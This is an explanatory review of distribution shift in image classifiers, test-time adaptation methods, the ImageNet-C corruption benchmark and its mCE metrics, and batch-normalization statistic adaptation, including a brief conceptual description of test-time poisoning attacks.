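# Corruption benchmarks and test-time adaptation of vision models: why models adapt after deployment, and how this exposes them to poisoning

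## Why deployed vision models lose accuracy, and the ways to adapt them

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Developers train it on labeled photographs, measure its accuracy on photographs held back from training, and then deploy it, usually with its parameters frozen. The measured accuracy reliably predicts accuracy in use only while the new pictures resemble the training pictures. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, correctly classifies 76.1% of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. Its accuracy drops to about 18% on the most severely damaged pictures in ImageNet-C, which contains the same photographs with simulated damage such as noise, blur, fog or compression. The 18% is an average over types of damage that differ widely in their effect. Accuracy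 is 59.1% with altered brightness and 2.6% with impulse noise, a scatter of wrongly colored pixels.

One response is test-time adaptation (TTA), in which the trained model adjusts itself during use, with only the unlabeled images it receives. Most TTA methods draw on several images at a time, so the prediction for one image depends on the others that arrive with it. Much of the gain in accuracy comes from this dependence, but it also lets an attacker who controls some of the images influence the predictions for the others.

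### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If x is an image and y is its correct label, then P(x) describes how often each image occurs, P(y) describes how often each label occurs, and P(y|x) describes which label is correct for a given image. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) classifies shifts by which of these distributions changes.

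In a covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Sreeram and colleagues give the example of wildfire smoke, which tints everything in a camera's view orange, though a car is still a car. In a label shift, P(y) changes while the appearance of each class, P(x|y), stays the same. A wildlife camera may photograph mostly deer in one season and mostly foxes in the next. In a concept shift, the correct label for a given image changes. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) describes a model for inspecting used machine parts that had learned to associate certain surface irregularities with defects. The same kind of irregularity was acceptable on one slightly worn casting in the test data.

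The distinction matters because an adapting model has no labels. A covariate shift changes the images themselves, for instance their contrast or color. A pure concept shift leaves P(x) unchanged, so no method that uses only unlabeled images can correct it. Label shift can be mistaken for covariate shift. A run of white arctic hares and a fogged lens both make a group of images paler, and a method that "corrects" for the hares will harm the model's predictions. Xiao and Snoek observe that the large majority of TTA methods address covariate shift. ImageNet-C contains this kind of shift by design, since its corruptions alter the pixels but not the labels.

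### What changes after deployment

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes deployed models' loss of accuracy to changes of sensor, environment and domain, and to drift over time. Switching to a different tissue scanner in a hospital is one example of a changed sensor. The *SCORPION* dataset (2025) contains tissue samples that were each imaged by five different scanners. The tissue is the same in all five images, so any disagreement between a model's predictions comes from the scanner.

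Larger models have not solved this problem. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found scanner bias in pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tissue images for use across tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them. All ten strongly encoded the medical center an image came from, and the center was easier to predict from their features than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on these features got the cancer type wrong, they confused the image with images of other classes from the same center. The training data may be part of the cause. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each site code in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive, stands for one institution paired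 with one cancer type. A model can therefore learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease. Simple corrections are not enough. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of 20 models in which accuracy still dropped between centers after both the stain colors were standardized and the models' internal features were corrected.

Weather and light change on the road, but earlier driving datasets were either small or contained mostly normal conditions. To fill this gap, *ACDC* (2021) provides 4,006 driving images, split equally among fog, night, rain and snow, each paired with an image of the same scene in normal conditions.

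In factories, dirt can also reduce accuracy. Bestari and Zulfa (2026), in *Real-Time Conveyor Belt Defect Detection via Edge TPU-Accelerated YOLOv11 on Raspberry Pi*, installed a camera system over a conveyor belt in an Indonesian cement plant. Dust settled on the belt and the lens, lowered the contrast between small punctures and the surrounding rubber, and occasionally made the system miss a defect. Training the model on blurred and noisy copies of its images did not prevent this. The best remedy for a covariate shift is sometimes physical, and they recommended fitting a wiper or an air nozzle to the camera housing.

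They give no figure for the loss. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) reports losses under simulated drift in factory images. It measures AUROC, the probability (here in percent) that a defective item gets a higher anomaly score than a sound one, so 50 is chance. One detector fell from 91.6 to 74.4, and another from 90.7 to 48.6. On a separate dataset with real changes in lighting, background and camera angle, the same detectors lost 1.6 and 3.7 points. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ, but it suggests that losses under simulated drift may not predict losses at a particular site.

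Ecologists leave motion-triggered cameras, called camera traps, in the field, and the images vary between locations and over time. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites a study of Canadian park images in which the best classifier was 95.6% accurate at the locations it had trained on and 68.7% at new ones. A fixed camera keeps photographing the same background, which models learn to rely on. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 cameras for at least six months each. Without any adjustment, BioCLIP 2, a large model for recognizing species, exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 of them but scored between 50% and 80% at another 162. The vegetation and weather at each site changed, which is a covariate shift, and so did the mix of animals, which is a label shift.

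### Six remedies and the data they need

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) classifies adaptation methods by the data they require and by whether they act during training or at test time. Augmentation and source-free adaptation fit the same scheme. "Source" means the training data, "target" means the data the model receives in deployment, and the "source model" is the trained model before adaptation.

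| Approach | Source data needed to adapt | Target data needed | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Yes, labeled | None | In training |
| Fine-tuning | No | Labeled | Before use, or in periodic updates |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Yes, labeled | Unlabeled, alongside the source data | In training |
| Source-free adaptation | No | Unlabeled, the whole set at once | After training, before prediction |
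| Test-time training | Only beforehand, in an altered training run | Unlabeled, as it arrives | In use |
| Fully test-time adaptation | No | Unlabeled, as it arrives | In use |

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, for example with noise added or colors changed, so that the model tolerates such changes later. It requires no extra computation or guesswork after deployment, but it uses no information about the conditions the model encounters.

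Fine-tuning is further training on labeled target images, and it gives the model the most information of the six. It can also work with few labels and little computing time. Fergus adapted a French camera-trap classifier to 28 British classes, and 4,270 labeled image crops gave about the same accuracy on new data as ten times that number. A run took about 22 minutes on one graphics processor. But fine-tuning can lower accuracy even when the labels are correct. Jeon and colleagues updated their model with all the labeled images a camera had produced so far, then tested it on the next interval, typically a month. Across 20 cameras, plain fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%. There were few images of some species, and the next interval differed from the last. Changing fewer parameters and compensating for rare species raised the average to 82.2%. Since a model can get worse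 by learning from correct labels, one that learns from its own predictions needs at least as much monitoring.

Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network on labeled source images and unlabeled target images together, so that it learns features that work for both. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, note that this can be impractical when the source data are private, as medical images often are. Access to the source data can greatly improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested adaptation from handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) to photographs of house numbers (SVHN), which is a difficult shift. The source model got 71.3% of the house numbers wrong, and a method that trained jointly on both datasets cut the error to 38.7%. Their own method, Tent, which used only the model and the unlabeled target images, raised the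 source model's error to 79.8%.

Source-free adaptation works without the source data and goes through the entire unlabeled target set, often repeatedly, before giving its final predictions. Liang and colleagues count it as a form of test-time adaptation, while Xiao and Snoek treat it as a different setting because it adapts the model in a separate stage. The distinction matters in practice because a car or a factory camera cannot wait for all its images before making predictions.

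Test-time training adapts a network as test images arrive, but requires a change to how the network is first trained. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a network on two tasks that share its early layers. One was to name the object in a picture, and the other was to tell whether the picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Training minimized the sum of the two losses. The rotation task needs no human labels, because the correct answer is the rotation the program applied, so the method can also train on test images. When one arrives, the method rotates it, adjusts the shared layers to reduce the rotation loss, and then classifies the image. The standard version discards the adjustment after each image, while the online version carries it over to the next.

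Sun and colleagues compared the online version of test-time training with a domain adaptation method that had access to the whole unlabeled test set during training. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, test-time training made fewer errors on 13 of 15 corruption types. They attribute this to domain adaptation needing features that work for both clean and corrupted images, whereas a model that adapts during use can forget the clean ones. Forgetting them helps as long as the model doesn't have to classify clean images again.

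Fully test-time adaptation has the fewest requirements. It needs only a trained model and a stream, the sequence of inputs that the model receives, and it doesn't change the training procedure. Because it has no labels, it needs a substitute for them. Tent uses the model's own confidence. Niu and colleagues warn that signals of this kind depend on the source model's confidence still being a fair guide to its accuracy, and can otherwise reinforce confident mistakes. For example, *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) brought test-time adaptation to an industrial platform for inspecting aircraft engine blades. The images contain few defects, so the model's guesses are often wrong or missing when they serve as labels.

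### The case for adapting in use, and the main objection

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for working under such restrictions. The first is availability, because a developer may release a model without its training data to save bandwidth, protect privacy or guard a commercial asset. The second is efficiency, because reprocessing the source data during use may take more computation than the device can spare. The third is accuracy, because an unadapted model may be too inaccurate to serve its purpose. The first two are arguments against methods that need source data. Only the third is a reason to let a model change during use, and its strength depends on how much accuracy the model would lose without adaptation.

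Developers can foresee fog, night and a new scanner, so they can train a model for these shifts, test it and deploy it without changing it afterwards. A critic could therefore argue that the loss in accuracy is avoidable. Sreeram and colleagues accept that safety-critical systems may train on the shifts their builders anticipate, but argue that no training set can cover every combination of conditions and that TTA is for the shifts that remain. Training for one shift can also reduce accuracy on another. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which training on Gaussian noise, a fine random grain, improved accuracy on that noise but reduced it on fog and low contrast.

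Adaptation can still improve accuracy after good training. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) adapted models that had already been trained with the same augmentations its adaptation method uses. On Camelyon17, a benchmark of tissue images from several hospitals, accuracy rose from 74.09% to 77.27%. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, it rose from 41.83% to 43.29%, and on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, from 62.97% to 63.33%. So the two approaches can be combined, but the gains are modest, and the smallest would hardly justify running a model that changes unsupervised. An operator who knows what conditions the model will face and can collect images of them has good reason to train on those images first, then check whether adaptation is still needed.

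### Batch normalization and poisoning

Many TTA methods work through batch normalization layers, which are found in ResNet-50 and most convolutional networks of its generation. Each layer of such a network turns the image into a set of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers recording how strongly some pattern appears at each position. A batch normalization layer rescales every channel separately. During training, the network processes images in groups called batches. For each channel, the layer computes the mean μ and the variance σ² over all positions in all images of the batch, then replaces each value x with γ(x − μ)/σ + β. The scale γ and the shift β, known as affine parameters, are learned. After training, the layer normally takes μ and σ² from a running average over the training data, so the output for an image depends on that image alone. Noise or fog changes the typical values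 in each channel, so the stored statistics no longer fit. Benz and colleagues found that the statistics vary little between batches with different content but noticeably between clean and corrupted batches, which suggests that they capture something like the style of the images. The obvious fix is to compute μ and σ² from the incoming images instead. This assumes that those images share one condition, and Benz and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of driving, where the weather usually holds for a while. It also means that every image in the batch influences the output for every other.

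This influence makes possible an attack that a frozen model does not allow. In an evasion attack, someone alters their own input, for example by adding a faint pattern to a photograph, so that the model mislabels it, and other users are unaffected. In training-data poisoning, the attacker adds bad examples to the training set, which requires access to it before the model is built. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) described test-time poisoning, in which the attacker submits crafted images to a model already in use. Adapting to these images makes the model mislabel the unaltered images of ordinary users. The attacker does not need to access the training data or alter the victims' images. The harm can spread through the normalization statistics, which the whole batch shares, or through updates to the model's parameters, which can also affect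 later batches. Methods that adapt to one image at a time and then reset, like the standard version of test-time training, are not vulnerable. Wu and colleagues acknowledged this but left these methods out of their study, noting that they usually perform worse than methods that use a whole batch.

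## ImageNet-C: how corruption robustness is measured

Much of the evidence on how much accuracy frozen models lose on corrupted images comes from ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it as a shared test, so that researchers could not pick the distortions that suited their own model.

### The corrupted images

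Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that damage images in 15 ways, called corruptions, and applied each at five strengths, called severities, to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. Each photograph therefore has 75 damaged versions, for a total of 3.75 million images. The corruptions fall into four groups.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Poor light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
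| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A badly focused camera, a frosted window, a camera moving quickly or rushing toward an object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice crystals on a lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting conditions, stretching of small regions, enlargement of a low-resolution image, lossy file compression |

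The programs vary the damage where possible, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

Severity 1 can be almost invisible, while severity 5 can ruin the picture. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. Corruptions at the same severity can also differ in difficulty. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) describes an attempt to add six simulated sensor faults to the benchmark's scale. The researchers adjusted each fault by measuring how much it changed 500 images per dataset, but at severity 5 the new faults were still often harsher than the existing corruptions. They concluded that severities are comparable within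 one corruption but not between corruptions. The original 15 corruptions also differ in difficulty. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, misclassifies 56.5% of images under altered brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise, averaged over the five severities.

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) criticize ImageNet-C for including three kinds of noise and four of blur but no rotation, translation or partly hidden objects. They tested whether the noises and blurs are separate problems by training networks on one kind and testing them on the others. On images blurred as if by frosted glass, an ordinary network kept 74% of its clean accuracy, while a network trained on defocus blur but not on glass blur kept 98%. If the blurs overlap this much, and the noises do too, seven of the 15 corruptions largely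 measure two abilities. But the experiment used only five broad classes, such as birds and dogs, and Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one blur did not prepare a network for others. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists later datasets that extend the range of corruptions, including ImageNet-3DCC, which uses the three-dimensional geometry of a scene to make them more realistic.

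### The rule against training on the test

The benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles kinds of damage it was not trained on. Training on the 15 corruptions would raise the score without showing that the model could handle other kinds. The first version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), ruled out training on any of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. The 2019 version discourages it and asks researchers to state whether they did it. Researchers may still train with other distortions and with ordinary cropping and mirroring.

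Researchers still need corrupted images to choose settings such as the learning rate, so Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changed color saturation. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) chose their adaptation settings on these four and kept them fixed for the 15 test corruptions. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) took similar care in *AugMix*, which trains a model on blends of randomly altered copies of each photograph and rewards it for giving the copies similar predictions. They took the alterations from an existing collection, but first removed changes of contrast, color, brightness and sharpness because these overlap with the test.

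Test-time adaptation doesn't fit this rule well, because many methods update the model on the corrupted test images, though without labels. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) point out that the original protocol assumes the model classifies each image separately, and they propose also reporting scores after adaptation. The dataset's layout favors adaptation, because a researcher who tests one corruption and severity at a time gives the model up to 50,000 images in a row with the same damage.

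### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average. Let f be the classifier, x an image, y its correct label, and c a corruption drawn from a set C according to how often it occurs in the real world. Then:

corruption robustness = average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Corruption robustness is the probability that the model correctly classifies an image altered by a corruption drawn from a distribution C. ImageNet-C approximates C with 15 equally weighted corruptions, a mix that is unlikely to match the corruptions in any particular camera's images.

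Adversarial robustness assumes an opponent who knows the classifier and looks for the most harmful change:

adversarial robustness = minimum over δ with ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Here δ is a pattern added to the pixels and b is a small limit on its size. Read literally, the formula applies one pattern to all images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses a stricter definition that allows a different pattern for each image. A model gets credit for an image only if its answer stays correct under every permitted pattern. Computing this exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and report the remaining accuracy, which a better attack may later lower. The ImageNet-C average requires no search for harmful patterns, since anyone can run the model on all 75 versions.

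Average accuracy can be much higher than worst-case accuracy. A hypothetical classifier with 90% accuracy on 14 corruptions and 0% on the fifteenth averages 84%, but its accuracy is 0% against an opponent who can choose the corruption.

The evidence is mixed on whether corruption robustness and adversarial robustness are linked. Laugros and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the two are independent. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a partial link when they tested a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defense that attackers had already broken. The network's predictions changed about 41% less often under small everyday changes to the image. Neither result makes a good ImageNet-C score evidence of safety against an attacker, whether the model adapts or stays frozen.

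### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

To put easy and hard corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's, though they note that any reference model would do. Write E(c, s) for the percentage of images the model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and A(c, s) for AlexNet's percentage. With both sums running over the five severities, the corruption error is:

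CE(c) = Σ E(c, s) / Σ A(c, s)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better. AlexNet scores exactly 100, and a model can score higher, as the compact network SqueezeNet did with 104.4.

A model can have a low mCE simply because it is accurate on all images, clean ones included. To isolate the effect of the damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtract each model's error on clean images:

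relative CE(c) = Σ [E(c, s) − E(clean)] / Σ [A(c, s) − A(clean)]

The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions. The 2019 paper prints this formula without the square brackets, which leaves it unclear whether to subtract the clean error once or at every severity. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) includes the brackets, and the published results confirm them. AlexNet has a clean error of 43.5% and an average error of 88.6% under Gaussian noise. ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9%, and its corruption error of 80% under Gaussian noise implies an average error of about 70.9%. Subtracting the clean error at every severity gives (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5), or 104%, which matches the published value, while subtracting it once would give 83%.

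As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model misclassifies 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of foggy images at severities 1 to 5, and AlexNet misclassifies 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The sums are 250 and 350, so the model's corruption error is 250/350, or 71.4%. If the clean error is 24% for the model and 43.5% for AlexNet, subtracting it at each of the five severities leaves sums of 130 and 132.5. The relative corruption error is therefore 130/132.5, or 98.1%.

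The 71.4% means that the model makes about seven mistakes in fog for every ten that AlexNet makes. The 98.1% means that fog lowers the model's accuracy by nearly as much as it lowers AlexNet's, an average of 26 percentage points compared with 26.5. Almost all of the model's advantage over AlexNet in fog is therefore also present on clean images.

Both measures can be misleading. A classifier that guesses at random has a relative mCE of about zero, because its accuracy does not drop when images are corrupted, even though it is useless. The mCE gives more weight to corruptions that AlexNet handles well, so cutting a model's average error by one percentage point lowers its corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise. Schneider and colleagues note that mCE is only one possible way of averaging, and they also report plain accuracy.

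### What the 2019 tests found

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks that had trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. These are some of their results:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
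| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell by almost half and mCE fell by 23 points, but relative mCE rose slightly. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because it made fewer mistakes overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed.

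DenseNets and ResNeXts, which combine features in more elaborate ways than ResNets, were exceptions to that conclusion. They did better on both measures, and their larger versions did better still. ResNeXt-50 has nearly the same clean error as ResNet-50 but a relative mCE 16 points lower. The averages also hide large differences between corruptions. ResNet-50's relative corruption error was 62% for brightness and 146% for elastic transformation, meaning that its error rose much less than AlexNet's under the first and much more under the second.

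Testing on many kinds of corruption also reveals remedies that help with one problem but worsen another. When Hendrycks and Dietterich removed noise from every image before classifying it, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that the filter also removed fine detail from images that had no noise. Evening out local contrast instead, with some further training, lowered the mCE to 74.5. Training on photographs repainted in various artistic styles lowered it to 69.3.

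### The smaller versions

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same 15 corruptions and five severities to the CIFAR test sets. Each test set has 10,000 original images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 classes for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. Experiments run much faster on these benchmarks than on ImageNet-C, so many adaptation studies use them alongside it or instead of it. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues report plain error on them, without dividing by AlexNet's error. Averaged over four network designs, standard training gave 29.0% error on CIFAR-10-C and 55.6% on CIFAR-100-C, and training with AugMix reduced these to 12.5% and 38.3%.

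In the 2018 version of their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich warned that robustness on 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones. Rusak and colleagues later compared two ways of adapting a model using its own predictions, and found that one was slightly better on ImageNet-C and the other on CIFAR-10-C, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels.

The 2019 paper also introduced ImageNet-P, which measures how often a model's prediction flips as an image changes slightly from frame to frame in a short sequence.

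### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

The same frozen ResNet-50 can appear in the literature with any of these figures:

| Quantity | ResNet-50 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 23.9% | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| Error over all corruptions and severities | 60.8% | Schneider and colleagues |
| Error at severity 5 only | 82.0% | Rusak and colleagues |
| mCE | 76.7 | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
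| Relative mCE | 105.0 | Hendrycks and Dietterich |

The 60.8% and 82.0% figures are for the same model. The first covers all five severity levels and the second only the most severe, which accounts for the entire 21-point gap. A reader who found them in separate papers might think they came from two very different models.

An mCE is also usually about a quarter larger than the plain error rate behind it, because it is measured relative to AlexNet, whose average error over the 15 corruptions is 78.9%. An mCE of 76.7 therefore doesn't mean that 76.7% of images were misclassified. For a much stronger model, EfficientNet-L2, Rusak and colleagues report an mCE of 22.0 after adaptation, corresponding to an error of 17.1%. Improvements look larger in mCE as well. In Schneider and colleagues' results, AugMix training lowers ResNet-50's mCE by 11.4 points but raises its accuracy by 9.1 points. No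 fixed ratio converts an mCE into an error at severity 5, because that error depends on how steeply the model's errors rise with severity.

Scores called "mCE" are not always calculated the same way. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses the name for a plain average error over 19 corruptions, without dividing by AlexNet's errors. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, uses the original formula but with 49 corruptions and a different reference model. Croce and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking models on plain accuracy, averaged over corruptions and severities. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have also prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways.

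Papers on test-time adaptation mostly report results only at severity 5, which *WISE-ATTA* (2026) calls standard practice. Sreeram and colleagues did so in *Tempora*, but Wu and colleagues ran most of their poisoning experiments at severity 3. Subtracting the damage they measured at severity 3 from gains reported at severity 5 would mix results from two different tests.

The number of images also varies. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) observes that most earlier work in its field uses a subset of ImageNet-C supplied by RobustBench, with 5,000 images per corruption instead of 50,000. Wu and colleagues also used 5,000, as does *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025). The smaller sample makes the measurement less precise. If a model's true accuracy on a corruption is 50%, chance alone can move the measured value by about 1.4 points in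 either direction with 5,000 images, compared with 0.4 points with 50,000 (95% ranges). The subset also changes the task for an adapting model, which has a tenth as many images to learn from and less time for its errors to build up.

Two adaptation papers can use the same images at the same severity and still test different things. Sreeram and colleagues reset the model before each new corruption. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) lets the model keep its changes from one corruption to the next, and averages the ImageNet-C error over ten different orders because the order can affect the result. Papers also start from different models. Before adaptation, a ResNet-18 that Rusak and colleagues trained had 25.5% error on CIFAR-10-C, while one in an earlier study they compared it with had 42.4%. A method that starts from the weaker model can show a much larger gain.

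The most trustworthy comparison is therefore between the adapted and unadapted versions of one model within a single study. Even then, an average over 15 corruptions can hide cases where adaptation made the model worse. For this reason, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), a study on CIFAR-10-C, argues for reporting results by corruption and severity. For example, an operator whose cameras mostly operate in fog needs the result for fog at a realistic severity more than any average.

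## Recomputing batch normalization statistics on corrupted images

ImageNet-C scores each image separately, so a model can't use the thousands of foggy pictures it has processed to adjust to the next one. Schneider and colleagues argued in 2020 that this is stricter than many real uses require. All the images from one X-ray machine share its peculiarities, dirt on a factory camera affects every part it photographs, and a car's camera in a sandstorm records the same conditions in frame after frame. A model in such a setting receives many unlabeled examples of one corruption and could adjust to it, so its ordinary ImageNet-C score understates the robustness it could reach. They did not claim this for every setting. When a website accepts photographs from anyone, for example, there is no reason to expect consecutive images to share a corruption.

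They therefore proposed scoring each model without adaptation, after adaptation to batches of eight images, and after adaptation to all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity. Their method uses no labels and changes no learned parameters.

### Replacing the stored statistics

Suppose a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on the training images, but mean 2 and variance 4 on foggy images. A deployed network still normalizes with the stored training statistics, so the channel's values on foggy images stay centered on 2, with twice the usual standard deviation. The next layer then receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

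The remedy is to compute each batch normalization layer's statistics from a batch of n corrupted images, just as the network computed them from each training batch. In common software, this only requires switching the normalization layers back to training mode.

A small batch gives unreliable statistics, so Schneider and colleagues mix them with the stored ones. With s for the training (source) statistics and t for those of the test batch, the layer uses:

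mean = N/(N + n) · μ_s + n/(N + n) · μ_t

variance = N/(N + n) · σ_s² + n/(N + n) · σ_t²

N is a pseudo sample size: the training statistics count as much as N extra images would. N = 0 ignores them, and a very large N ignores the batch. For an activation of 3 in the foggy channel, leaving out the learned scale and shift, the results are:

| Statistics used | Mean | Variance | Normalized value |
|---|---|---|---|
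| Training only | 0 | 1 | (3 − 0)/1 = 3 |
| Equal mix (N = n) | 1 | 2.5 | (3 − 1)/1.58 ≈ 1.26 |
| Batch only | 2 | 4 | (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 |

A value of 3 is extreme compared with the training images, but normalizing with the statistics of a foggy batch passes it to the next layer as only slightly above average.

### How many images the method needs

Schneider and colleagues measured ResNet-50's mCE for many combinations of n and N. The unadapted score is 76.7.

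| Images in the batch (n) | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 64 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 61.7 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

Giving a single image's statistics half the weight (n = 1, N = 1) makes ResNet-50 worse than AlexNet, which has an mCE of 100. With N = 16, a single image lowers the mCE to 71.4. This achieves over a third of the full gain while each prediction still depends on only one image. Without the training statistics (N = 0), the method needs about 8 images to beat the unadapted model. Gains are small beyond 32 to 64 images.

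The best N depends on how far the corruption has moved the statistics. Schneider and colleagues analyzed this for one channel, treating each image as a single independent value. For the mean, their analysis gives an expected squared error of:

[N² (μ_t − μ_s)² + n σ_t²] / (N + n)²

The first term is the error from using an outdated training mean, and the second is the sampling error from a small batch. Their sum is smallest at N = σ_t²/(μ_t − μ_s)², whatever the batch size. The best N is 16 for a channel whose mean has shifted by a quarter of a standard deviation, and 1 for the foggy channel, whose mean has shifted by a full standard deviation. No single N is best for all of a network's thousands of channels, because their means shift by different amounts. Schneider and colleagues chose N using ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions, and recommend values between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer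 than 32 images.

### The gains on corrupted images

With full adaptation, ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2 and its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, the larger ResNeXt-101 had the same mCE without adaptation. Schneider and colleagues also tested all 25 ImageNet models in a standard software library, and every one improved, typically by about 10 points. Adaptation adds to the gains from better training, lowering the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix from 65.3 to 51.0. In concurrent work, Benz and colleagues computed the statistics from 32 random images per corruption and severity and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%.

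Because new statistics raised accuracy without any change to the learned weights, Schneider and colleagues concluded that the features the network relies on are still present in corrupted images, but shifted and rescaled. If noise and blur had destroyed those features, recomputing the statistics could not have helped.

The gain from this method varies widely between corruptions. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* applied it to a WideResNet on CIFAR-10-C, in batches of 200, and found an average gain of 12.2 points. Accuracy rose from 86.9% to 90.4% at severity 1 and from 56.5% to 79.6% at severity 5. It rose by 25.9 points on noise, 14.4 on blur and 7.3 on digital corruptions. The gain was smallest on weather, at 4.6 points, although bad weather on the road is a common argument for the method. Adaptation lowered accuracy in 7 of the 75 conditions, all of them mild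 changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus that the model already handled well.

Schneider and colleagues also asked whether batch normalization was the problem. They trained networks with group normalization, which computes statistics over groups of channels within each image and so needs neither stored statistics nor a batch. A ResNet-50 with group normalization scored 72.4, better than the unadapted batch normalization model (76.7) but much worse than the adapted one (62.2). The three models ranked in the same order at 101 and 152 layers. Schneider and colleagues suggest that corruption also shifts the internal values of networks without batch normalization, but that this shift is harder to correct because it isn't confined to a few stored numbers.

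### The size of the shift and the error

If the shift in statistics causes the errors, a larger shift should cause more of them. Schneider and colleagues measured the shift with the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For one channel, in units of the training spread, the squared distance is:

[(μ_t − μ_s)² + (σ_t − σ_s)²] / σ_s²

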